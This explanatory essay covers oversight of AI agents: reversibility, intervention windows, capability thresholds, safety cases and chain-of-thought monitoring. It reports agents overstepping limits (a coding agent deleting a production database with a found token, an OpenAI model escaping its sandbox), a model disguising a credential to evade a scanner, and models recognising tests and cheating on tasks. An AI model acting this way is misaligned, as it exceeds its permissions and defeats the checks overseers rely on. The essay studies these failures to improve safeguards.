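# Keeping powerful AI systems inspectable, reversible and accountable

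## What it means for an AI system to be inspectable, reversible and accountable

An AI system is inspectable if people can find out what it is doing, reversible if they can undo what it has done, and accountable if a named person or organisation has to answer for it. These properties began to matter in practice when companies started connecting AI models to databases, email accounts, payment systems and live software, where a mistake changes something outside the conversation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that releases of such systems accelerated sharply in 2025 and that the systems also became more autonomous.

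### A maintenance agent and its parts

Suppose a firm uses an AI system for maintenance. The system can read and write the firm's customer database, email customers and deploy code, which means putting new versions of the firm's software into live use. An engineer asks it to find and merge duplicate customer entries and stop the website from creating more.

The system is built around a model, a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them. During training, software runs the model on many examples, scores the outputs and adjusts the weights slightly so that the next outputs score better. Because nobody writes down the rules that the finished model follows, an engineer who wants to know why it merged two particular customers will learn little from reading its code.

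A model alone changes nothing outside itself. It becomes an agent when other software lets it pursue a task over many steps by calling tools. To make a tool call, the model writes a request, such as a database query, in a fixed format. The surrounding software recognises the format, runs the query and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. The model usually also writes out some working, called its chain of thought, where it might note that two entries share an address and a phone number and probably belong to one person. The duplicates task could take several hundred calls, first to search the database, then to merge entries, then to email each affected customer, and finally to change the code of the sign-up form.

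### Capacity to act

How much protection the firm needs depends on the agent's capacity to act, meaning what it can change in the world given its skill, access, speed, number of copies and running time. Skill comes mostly from the model. The people who set up the agent largely control the other four, and they can adjust them without changing the model's weights.

Suppose the firm first gives the agent read-only access to the database. The agent can search for duplicates and hand the engineer a list, and a bad list wastes an hour of the engineer's time. With write access, the same model applying the same bad rule merges the records of thousands of unrelated customers. Deployment rights add further risk, because code the agent installs keeps running after the agent has stopped. They also widen its other permissions. The website writes to the customer database, so an agent that can rewrite the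 website can change the database even if its own database permission is read-only. Read-only access is also risky, because an agent that can read customer records and reach the internet can leak them.

An agent's access includes whatever it can find, as well as what its operators meant to give it. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent was working on something unrelated when it found an access token, a string that works like a password, on the user's machine. It used the token to delete the storage volume that held the database. Railway offers tokens limited to a single project, but this one gave access to everything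 in the customer's account.

Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said that a single call had deleted the company's database and its volume-level backups, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours. Agents can also act this quickly when no single command deletes everything. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that another coding agent, Claude Code, deleted about 466 files a second. Nobody can approve or refuse steps at that pace, and an agent makes more changes before it is stopped if it works faster or takes longer to halt.

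AI systems are harder to oversee when they run many copies of an agent. Some systems create, clone and destroy short-lived agents as a task requires, and Casper and colleagues note that Anthropic's framework for managed agents sets a hard limit on how many can run at once in a session. Long runs also make oversight harder, because an early mistake becomes the starting point for later steps, and material the agent has stored in memory can shift its behavior away from what its operators tested.

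### The three properties

Inspectability is how well people can find out what a system is doing, and why, in time to act on it. For the maintenance agent, a list of tool calls with their contents and results shows what it did. Finding out why is harder. An engineer can read the chain of thought or examine the model's internal numerical activity, but neither is guaranteed to show what caused a particular call. Casper and colleagues treat the two separately. Their principle of auditability requires that authorised people can reconstruct an agent's decisions and actions, while their principle of legibility deals with reasoning that operators and users cannot follow. Timing matters because some actions finish quickly. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so even a flawless explanation after that would have been too late to prevent it.

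Reversibility is the extent to which people can undo the effects of an action or of deploying a system. It also includes who can undo them and within what time. Sometimes exact restoration is possible, which means returning the affected state to what it was before. For example, if an AI agent overwrites a phone number, an engineer with a saved copy can put the original back. But if the agent has emailed 4,000 customers to tell them that their accounts are closed, the firm can only take a compensating action, such as sending a second email with an apology. A compensating action offsets the earlier action without erasing it.

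*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the prior state in full. Whoever undoes the action must already have the power to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The email fails the last condition as soon as it reaches a customer, even if the customer never opens it.

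These conditions depend on the surroundings as much as on the action, so simple lists of irreversible actions are unreliable. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classifies deleting or overwriting data as irreversible, but at Railway this depended on how the customer deleted it. A customer who deleted a volume through the website's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, whereas the same deletion through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately and left the customer no way to undo it. Railway, as the host, did recover the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The car rental businesses still could not get back the 30 hours they had lost. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

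Accountability means that a named party must explain what a system does to another party and bear the consequences. The agent cannot be the party that answers. In *Accountability in Computer Systems*, Kroll (2020) distinguishes the machine, which the records describe, from the party that answers for it, which must be a person or organisation capable of holding responsibility. In the running example, the head of engineering might answer to the firm's directors, and the firm to its customers.

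Without such an arrangement in advance, responsibility is divided among several parties. At least four companies had some part in the PocketOS deletion: PocketOS itself, Anthropic, Railway and the maker of Cursor. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's process for issuing tokens had not made it obvious which scope to choose. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their share of the responsibility.

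### How each property relies on the others

Suppose the maintenance agent merges the accounts of a mother and daughter with the same name and address. Three weeks later the daughter complains that she can see her mother's invoices. Nobody could have undone the merge before then, because nobody had noticed it.

The engineers check the log. If it records only the new values, they can see what happened but cannot restore the two accounts. They can restore them if the log also records the old values, but they need to take care, because the mother has since paid a bill and restoring the old entry in full would erase her payment. If the log omits who set the task and under what permission, the engineers can still repair the accounts from the old values, but the directors cannot tell whose decision it was.

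A complete log can still be useless for both the repair and the inquiry if it runs to millions of lines in a format that only the original developer understood. Kroll points out that records do little for accountability if people ignore them, never see them or fail to act on them. The log must also be trustworthy. An agent with deployment rights could, by accident or otherwise, change the code that writes its own log, so the firm has to keep the log somewhere the agent cannot alter it.

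A similar problem arose in the PocketOS case. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, although Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters. A customer who sees this cannot tell whether the data can be recovered.

Inspection also depends on reversibility, because an undo period gives people more time to find mistakes. With a 48-hour delay on deletion, a person who checks the system once a day can catch a mistake that takes nine seconds to make. The delay doesn't help with emails already sent, so the firm might hold outgoing messages in a queue for an hour, or require a person to approve any message to more than a handful of customers.

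### One action, one run, one deployment

People can inspect or reverse a single tool call, an agent's whole run from instruction to finish, or the decision to deploy the agent. They can overlook a failure at one of these levels because they succeeded at another.

| | What people inspect | How they reverse it | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | The tool call, its result and the state before it | Restore the saved state or compensate | Whatever an outsider has seen, received or acted on |
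| One run | The sequence of calls and the chain of thought | Undo the calls in a workable order and discard the agent's accumulated context | Sent emails, and later work that builds on the run |
| A deployment | Patterns across many runs, and test results | Withdraw the agent's access and return to an earlier model or to manual work | Code the agent installed, and any copies of the weights that others hold |

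A run can go wrong even when each tool call in it looks reasonable. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's argument that incidents may result "from the specific order and combination of tool calls". For example, the maintenance agent's job includes reading customer addresses and sending email, and those two permissions are enough for it to send one customer's address to another.

Restarting a run is also different from undoing it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into its context (the information it has accumulated) and the changes it has made to the outside world. Operators can always roll back the context by deleting the later text, but they can reverse the outside changes only in part, depending on the actions. If the firm rewinds the duplicates task to the step before the emails and runs it again, the agent will have no record of the first batch in its context and may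 send a second.

A firm that uses an AI agent can reverse the deployment by taking the agent out of service. The developer of the underlying model can also withdraw it from every customer, but only while the developer controls the weights. Once the weights are published for download, anyone can keep a copy and modify it.

### Wiener's warning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the underlying worry long before such agents existed, in a December 1959 lecture that *Science* published the following May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the popular assumption that people can always interfere with a machine they have made. His evidence came from checkers programs that could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

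Wiener accepted that people might in principle understand any machine they build, but they could reach that understanding long after the machine had finished its task. A driver who sees a wall too late will hit it even if the brakes work. Wiener therefore argued that human understanding had to develop at the same pace as the machine's performance ("pari passu").

Wiener argued that the power to stop a machine is not enough, because an operator without timely information may not know when to use it. He compared such an operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand up without a sense of the body's position. He also described an automated bottle factory whose owner goes bankrupt after learning six months late that production should have stopped.

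In the best-known passage, Wiener describes a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it" ("efficiently" is sometimes misquoted as "effectively"). He explains that the machine's action is so fast and irrevocable that people lack the data to intervene before it is complete. In that case, he concludes, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

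Developers can respond to Wiener's warning in two ways. The first is to become quite sure of the machine's purpose. Much AI safety research aims at this, but the evidence is still weak. Casper and colleagues report that some models have begun to show signs of recognising when they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy. The second is to keep the machine open to interference by getting the data in time, slowing or stopping the action, and making it revocable. The warning applies fully to the maintenance agent's emails, but much less to its database edits if someone has kept a copy. Wiener's passage does not cover who should be accountable when interference fails, yet somebody needs a reason to keep the copies current and the stop button working.

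### The order of the work

For a firm preparing to deploy such an agent, these dependencies largely determine the order of the work. The firm first decides how much protection the agent needs based on what it can do, since an agent that can deploy code needs far more than one that can only read. Inspection comes next, because people cannot undo or stop what they have not noticed. The firm then arranges to keep records and names who will answer for what they contain. Once the prior state is on record, the firm can make the agent's actions recoverable and test that recovery works. It also needs a reliable way to stop the agent, which may otherwise keep making changes while engineers repair earlier ones. Only then can the firm add up all the money, computing power, delay and lost capability involved, and decide whether to proceed. That decision is hardest when the system would be useful, the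 safeguards are inadequate and a less careful developer might build it anyway.

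## Matching safeguards to what a system can do

Wiener wanted human understanding to keep pace with a machine's performance, but his 1960 paper gives no way to measure whether it does. For an agent that edits records, a firm can estimate this roughly by counting how many changes the agent could make after something goes wrong and before the agent stops, and how many of those nobody could undo.

### Counting the changes before a halt

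The time from the start of harmful activity to its halt is the intervention window. Someone, or some monitoring software, has to detect the problem. Someone then has to decide to stop the agent, and the stop has to take effect. The number of changes the agent can make in the meantime is its exposure:

exposure = action rate × (detection time + decision time + halt time)

The fraction of those changes that nobody can undo is the unrecoverable share, so:

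unrecoverable loss = exposure × unrecoverable share

Suppose the maintenance agent starts merging customer records under a faulty rule and makes 20 changes a second. A monitor flags the problem after 5 minutes, and an engineer takes 10 minutes to decide what to do. The halt takes 35 seconds, the limit that OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives for the company's own halt system. The agent therefore runs for 300 + 600 + 35 = 935 seconds and makes 18,700 changes. If 2% of those changes are unrecoverable, the firm can never undo 374 of them.

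Because the loss is a product, doubling the agent's speed doubles the loss unless another factor falls by half. At 40 changes a second, the firm can hold the loss at 374 by cutting the window to 467.5 seconds or the unrecoverable share to 1%.

| Setting | Exposure | Unrecoverable loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 18,700 | 374 |
| Speed doubles to 40 changes a second | 37,400 | 748 |
| The halt is instant | 18,000 | 360 |
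| The monitor pauses the agent itself, with no decision time | 6,700 | 134 |
| The firm limits the agent to 2 changes a second | 1,870 | 37 |
| Better backups cut the unrecoverable share to 1% | 18,700 | 187 |

In this example, a better stop button would help very little, since even a perfect one would save only 14 records. The agent makes 12,000 of its 18,700 changes while the engineer is deciding. The firm would do much better to have the monitor pause the agent first and let the engineer decide afterwards whether to resume it, though every false alarm would then interrupt useful work.

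Real windows can be longer than 935 seconds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) sets targets for the company's own research systems. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. A maintenance agent making 20 changes a second could make 72,000 in that hour, which doesn't include the time before detection or the time the halt itself takes.

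A fast agent may destroy everything it can reach before a monitor raises an alarm. In the alleged Claude Code incident, the agent deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, so an alarm from a monitor that needed 5 minutes would have come too late to save any of them. In such cases the exact length of the delay hardly matters, and the firm has to limit the agent's speed, restrict its access or keep good backups.

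### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every lost change equally. Losing 374 newsletter preferences is a nuisance, but wrongly closing 374 accounts could leave that many customers without service. A firm can partly correct for this by running the calculation separately for each type of action, using that type's own rate, share and cost per loss.

The estimate is also an average, so it doesn't show how losses cluster. If each of the 18,700 changes has an independent 2% chance of being unrecoverable, the firm will lose 374 on average, and usually within about 40 of that. If instead one hidden flaw determines whether the backups work at all, the firm has a 98% chance of losing nothing and a 2% chance of losing all 18,700, but the average is still 374. Running many copies of an agent makes clustering more likely, because the copies share a model and tend to make the same mistakes.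 Ten copies making 2 changes a second each have the same exposure as one copy making 20, provided that the engineer halts all ten and not just the copy that triggered the alert.

The unrecoverable share can also rise during the window, as customers read emails and staff act on altered records, so halving the window may prevent more than half the loss.

The formula is least useful for an action that is catastrophic by itself. If the agent publishes the whole customer database on the internet, the exposure is only one change, but better detection or halting won't retrieve the data. The firm has to prevent that action by withholding the permission or requiring a person's approval.

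### The safety range and the capability frontier

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, proposed a more general model in 2025. In this model, a developer's capability frontier is the most capable AI it has built or deployed, and its safety range is the capabilities it can handle safely. The danger comes when the frontier moves outside the safety range.

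In the model, a developer can prevent that in three ways, which Carlsmith calls security factors in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Safety progress widens the range. Risk evaluation shows where the range and the frontier lie. Capability restraint holds the frontier back when the range is too narrow.

The maintenance agent is a small example of this. Suppose the firm will accept at most 100 unrecoverable changes in one incident. If the window is 935 seconds and 2% of changes are unrecoverable, the agent's safety range ends at about 5.3 changes a second, well below the 20 it makes now. The firm can make safety progress by shortening the window to 250 seconds, or exercise restraint by limiting the agent to 5 changes a second. Either choice depends on risk evaluation, because the 2% estimate could be wrong. If the true share is 6%, the agent would lose 1,122 records at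 its current rate and window, and even 5 changes a second would be nearly three times too fast with that window.

Carlsmith acknowledges that a single line from safe to unsafe is a simplification. Capability has many dimensions, so a firm may be ready for an agent that edits records quickly but not for one that writes code slowly. A developer can also act less safely than it could, for example by switching off its approval queue before a deadline. Each developer has its own range and frontier, and being cautious gives a developer limited protection if another is reckless.

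### Whether safeguards can follow

Carlsmith's model implies that safeguards should be in place before a system gains the capability they are meant to contain. But developers often learn which safeguards they need by watching a system fail.

Under the formula, an incident can cause more unrecoverable changes if the agent speeds up before the firm shortens its intervention window. Suppose the agent's speed doubles every six months, while the firm needs a year to halve the window. Just before the window is halved, the agent is making 80 changes a second and could cause 1,496 unrecoverable changes in one incident. Halving the window reduces that to 748, still twice the original 374. If the firm instead doesn't raise the speed until it has shortened the window, the number never exceeds 374.

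OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the best-documented case of safeguards following a capability. The company had built a model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem. OpenAI gave some of its staff limited, monitored access. The model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user.

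In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which called for a public submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off outside systems, should have prevented this, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in the sandbox and posted the submission.

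OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cited it, including one from an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Nobody was hurt, and the contest arguably benefited, but OpenAI could not take the information back.

Another run shows why checks on single actions were not enough. The model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to its problem, and it tried to retrieve them. A scanner blocked the attempt because it recognised a login credential, so the model disguised the credential. The scanner was designed to check whether a particular piece of text contained a credential, and at each later step the text appeared to contain none. Anyone looking at the whole run could have seen that the model understood the block and worked around it. The model even wrote, in its comments to the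 user and in its reasoning, that it was avoiding the scanner.

OpenAI paused access and made several changes:

- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and trained this one to remember them better.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole run as it develops and can pause it. The user then examines the run and decides whether to continue.
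- It gave users a clearer view of what the model had done and when the monitor had stepped in.

To check the new system, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reported that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct and missed only low-severity cases. The test is encouraging but weak, because OpenAI published no detection rates and a replayed model does not always misbehave in the same way. The severity ratings also deserve some caution, since one "low-severity" miss was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, and it did no damage because it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

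OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so developers should also learn from limited deployment. A month later, after its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that its ability to understand, align and secure its models must stay ahead of their capabilities.

These positions are compatible if the first failures are small. A firm can let the maintenance agent edit 50 test records, study what goes wrong and improve the monitor, because losing those records would do little harm. It can't use the same trial and error to learn whether the agent will publish the customer database. So the safeguards that limit the worst outcome must come first, and those that catch lesser faults can be added later, provided that someone is watching the agent and can withdraw its access.

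### Capability thresholds

Large AI developers try to decide in advance when stronger safeguards become mandatory by setting capability thresholds, which are measured levels of ability. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US research institute, describes this approach as an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay development or deployment if necessary to ensure that they are. In a follow-up, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) called the triggering abilities tripwires and noted that most attempts to identify them had come from AI companies.

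The method saves money while models are weak, because the developer pays for costly safeguards only once a model needs them. It also requires the developer to choose its response before there is a finished product to sell.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, the company must reduce the risks during development, even if it never plans to release the model. A capable enough model can cause harm from inside the company, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

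OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It sets numbered tiers for several risks. For cyberattacks, a Tier 2 model removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plan and carry out novel attacks when given only a broad goal.

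The tiers for loss of control affect the intervention window. At Tier 2, a model can reliably evade many kinds of test, including monitoring of its chain of thought. At Tier 3, monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that the model is escaping human control, so detection time has no upper limit and the exposure formula no longer produces a usable result. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory.

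Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used similar triggers. Anthropic's 2025 policy required stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a threshold close to OpenAI's Tier 2 for the same risk. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and its September 2025 framework uses tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison by an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that all three companies had set conditions for halting development and deployment if their safeguards proved insufficient.

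More recently, the companies have disagreed about when to pause. OpenAI paused some training in August 2026 because a model called Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as the measures described there held. Anthropic would therefore pause in response to a failed safeguard, rather than a possible new ability. This avoids needless pauses, but it depends on noticing a failed safeguard before it leads to serious damage.

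The decision rests mainly with people inside each company. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. Fortune (2025) reported that this four-person committee, led by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, can halt a release it finds unsafe. Anthropic's 2025 policy left the final decision to its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind's framework leaves it to the company's governance bodies. None of these arrangements requires an outside party to agree, although some researchers have proposed thresholds common to all developers.

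Vague wording makes this more serious, because the people who decide whether a threshold has been crossed also face the consequences if it has. After the Hugging Face breach, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported a dispute over whether OpenAI had already crossed its Critical threshold. To meet that threshold, a model must find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the breach were severe enough. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that by August OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

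The developers' thresholds are only a starting point for the firm with the maintenance agent. They mostly concern what a model is able to do, but the firm also controls what the model can reach, so the firm can write its own if-then rules about access. For example, if the agent can edit records, someone must have restored a sample of edited records in a drill that month. If it can deploy code, a person must approve each release. These rules are easier to check than thresholds based on skill, because an engineer can read the agent's permissions from a settings page.

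### Safety cases before training continues

A threshold marks when a developer needs stronger safeguards, but doesn't show that those safeguards are good enough. While models were weak, developers could avoid having to show this by testing a model and finding it unable to cause severe harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) accepted such arguments for the models of the time but expected them to fail for more advanced ones. It began work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe within a particular training or deployment context. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) add that the argument must be defensible. Their standard is that the system be "acceptably safe", which is less than perfectly safe.

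OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) proposed applying the idea to training. A developer would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards the better attempts. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration. It doubted that developers could yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

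The financial journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, summarised what the documentation would have to cover. The training team would need evidence on alignment, containment and monitoring:

- For alignment, the team would check its training tasks for flaws that let a model score well by cheating. It would also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behavior in response.
- For containment, it would secure both the sandbox and the surrounding research systems, and have people continually attack them to find weaknesses.
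- For monitoring, it would show that its detectors catch known kinds of misconduct, and set deadlines for responding to serious alerts.

Another employee would then write a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk independently. The training team would have to respond to it. The case would go to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them could veto the run. Under the Preparedness Framework, by contrast, leadership as a whole can reject the advice it receives. The leaders responsible for the run would also be accountable for the case in their performance reviews. Everyone with a veto would still work for the company, although the board's safety committee and auditors would have access to the case.

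If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. This limits the formula's decision time when nobody is at their desk, but it helps less when an engineer acknowledges the alert and wrongly dismisses it. The developer would also need a plan to pause every affected run if it discovered something that undermined the case, such as a new security flaw.

Pausing a run does not remove what the model has already produced. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reported a further requirement that developers be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model's output. A misaligned model that had written training data for another model, or graded that model's answers, could pass on its faults even after the developer had switched it off.

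A firm could write a much shorter case for the maintenance agent. The claim might be that no single incident will permanently destroy more than 100 records. The evidence would include a speed limit that the agent cannot change, timed drills for detection and halting, and a restoration test on a random sample of edits. The case should also list what would invalidate it, such as a new permission or model version.

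### Sudden jumps in ability

Thresholds and safety cases both rely on tests, and a model's abilities might jump between one test and the next. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* raises this objection and cites in-context learning (a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input), which emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing power. A dangerous ability might therefore appear over a threefold increase or less.

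One reply is to test more often. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary of the framework's first version, describes testing at least every time effective training compute doubled, while Anthropic's policy at the time allowed a fourfold increase between tests. An ability that develops over a threefold increase could emerge entirely between two of Anthropic's tests. Testing at every doubling would put at least one test in that period, but the test would help only if it could detect a partly developed ability.

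Frequent testing also misses gains that come from outside training, as when people find better prompts for an unchanged model or connect it to better tools. The blogger Zvi argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no test team can find a model's abilities as thoroughly as people on the internet will after release, so developers should set thresholds low enough to leave a margin. OpenAI now treats its test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out, and it applied the strictest safeguards to Astra on preliminary evidence.

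A safety margin protects against a jump in capability only if the jump is smaller than the margin, and nobody knows how large the next jump will be. *The Checklist*, an essay that follows Anthropic's system of AI safety levels, acknowledges that the system is based on the assumption that risk and capability "track each other in a relatively predictable way".

The stronger reply is to limit the damage if the tests are wrong. A firm that receives a new version of its agent's model can start it with read-only access, regardless of the developer's test results, and then allow a few edits a minute on records the firm has copied. Any unexpected ability would then first appear while there is little the agent can act on. This works less well for the developer, because the model may gain the ability during training, before anyone has a reason to test for it. At that stage, the developer depends on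 the sandbox and on monitors that can recognise misconduct as it happens.

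## Inspecting a model's reasoning and internal activity

The monitors that look for misconduct in an agent's work are often AI models themselves. Whoever sets one up must first choose whether it will read the agent's outputs (including tool calls), its chain of thought, its internal activity (the numbers it computes as it runs), or all three.

Suppose an engineer tells the maintenance agent to reduce the number of duplicate customer entries to zero, and the agent deletes 300 entries instead of merging them. The log shows the deletions, but not whether the agent mistook the entries for empty test records or deleted them because that was the quickest way to reach zero. The agent's chain of thought might show which. If the agent wrote nothing about the choice, the engineer would have to look for the reason in its internal activity.

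A model's motive matters less when its action is plainly destructive. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report, OpenAI judged that tool calls alone would reveal many severe kinds of misconduct. Tool calls are much weaker evidence of sandbagging (doing badly on purpose), because a deliberate failure can look just like an unintentional one.

### Who can see what

| Evidence | Access needed | Who usually has it |
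|---|---|---|
| Outputs and tool calls | The agent's log | The firm that runs the agent |
| Chain of thought | The full text the model writes while working | The model's developer, some outside testers, and anyone running a downloadable model |
| Internal activity | The model's weights, and the computer it runs on | The developer, and anyone running a downloadable model |

A firm that rents its model sees less than the developer does. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared four large vendors using their documentation from May 2026. OpenAI gave customers only summaries of its models' reasoning. Google displayed the full reasoning in its own console but returned only a cryptographic signature to software that called the model. Amazon passed on whatever the original developer supplied. None of the four offered customers a way to monitor internal activity.

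Ansari also reported that Anthropic would return the raw chain of thought on request, but according to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, customers receive either a summary written by a different model or no reasoning text at all, and recent models return none by default. Ansari may have been describing older models, since *Extended thinking*, an earlier page, shows that Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning. Anthropic sends an encrypted copy of the full reasoning with each answer, which customers can store but can't read.

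Outside testers have also had incomplete access to models' reasoning. When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries from long simulated cyberattacks were missing. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's chain of thought on two of its three days of testing. It never had that access to the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with a model older than Sol.

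The firm in the running example should therefore expect to monitor tool calls and, at best, a summary of the model's reasoning. If it wants the full reasoning or internal activity monitored, it has to run a downloadable model or rely on the developer to do the monitoring.

### Why a model's written reasoning can be informative

A chain of thought is most useful as evidence when the model can't do the task without it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025). They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and more than a dozen other organisations.

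The argument starts from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. A transformer writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes numbers through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can reach earlier layers only if the model writes it down as a token and then reads that token.

Suppose a model has 100 layers and each can do one step of a calculation. If a task needs 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, the model can't finish it in a single pass. It has to write down intermediate results, much as a person does with long division.

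This shows that the information must be somewhere in the text, but not that people can understand it. Korbak and colleagues expect that people usually can, because models learn language from human writing and tend to keep using words in their ordinary sense. Models also often write out reasoning that they could have done silently. This helps a monitor, but it is less dependable than reasoning the model has to write out, because the model could stop doing it.

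The chain of thought is especially valuable to developers in reasoning models, which they train to work through problems at length. If training rewards only the final answer, it doesn't reward the model for making its reasoning look innocent. Some models have written phrases such as "Let's hack" before cheating on a task.

Korbak and colleagues warned that four changes in how developers build models could destroy this property:

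- Developers may greatly expand reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. Nothing in that reward keeps the reasoning in readable English, so it may drift into something people can't follow.
- They may train the chain of thought directly, for example by rewarding short or inoffensive reasoning. The model may then learn to write text that earns the reward but no longer reflects how it decides.
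- They may put pressure on it indirectly. The same weights often produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good can change the reasoning as well.
- They may adopt architectures that reason in internal numbers and need little or no text.

A model can change architecture without becoming much harder to monitor. DiffusionGemma is a version of Google's Gemma model that drafts and refines whole blocks of text rather than writing one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that monitoring worked about as well on it as on the ordinary Gemma. One likely reason is that it still writes its blocks in sequence, so its long reasoning passes through text.

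### Scoring legibility and coverage

Developers can notice such changes only if they measure the chain of thought regularly. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an easy way to do this in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). Their method gives the text two scores from 0 to 4, one for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and one for coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer).

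The same reasoning can score differently for legibility and coverage. Suppose someone asks in English for the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. A complete solution in German scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" scores 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it doesn't show where the 25 came from.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, follows written instructions to score chains of thought for legibility and coverage. To check the scoring, Emmons and colleagues deliberately damaged good chains of thought. Scrambling the wording lowered the legibility score to between 0 and 50% of the maximum, and removing steps lowered the coverage score.

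They then scored five models on difficult tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA (graduate-level science) and AIME (competition mathematics). They included only responses with correct answers, because a model that can't solve a problem may write confused reasoning for reasons unrelated to monitoring.

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
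| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro might have scored its own writing too favourably, so the scoring was repeated with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most scores barely changed, although Qwen3's legibility score fell to 93.6%.

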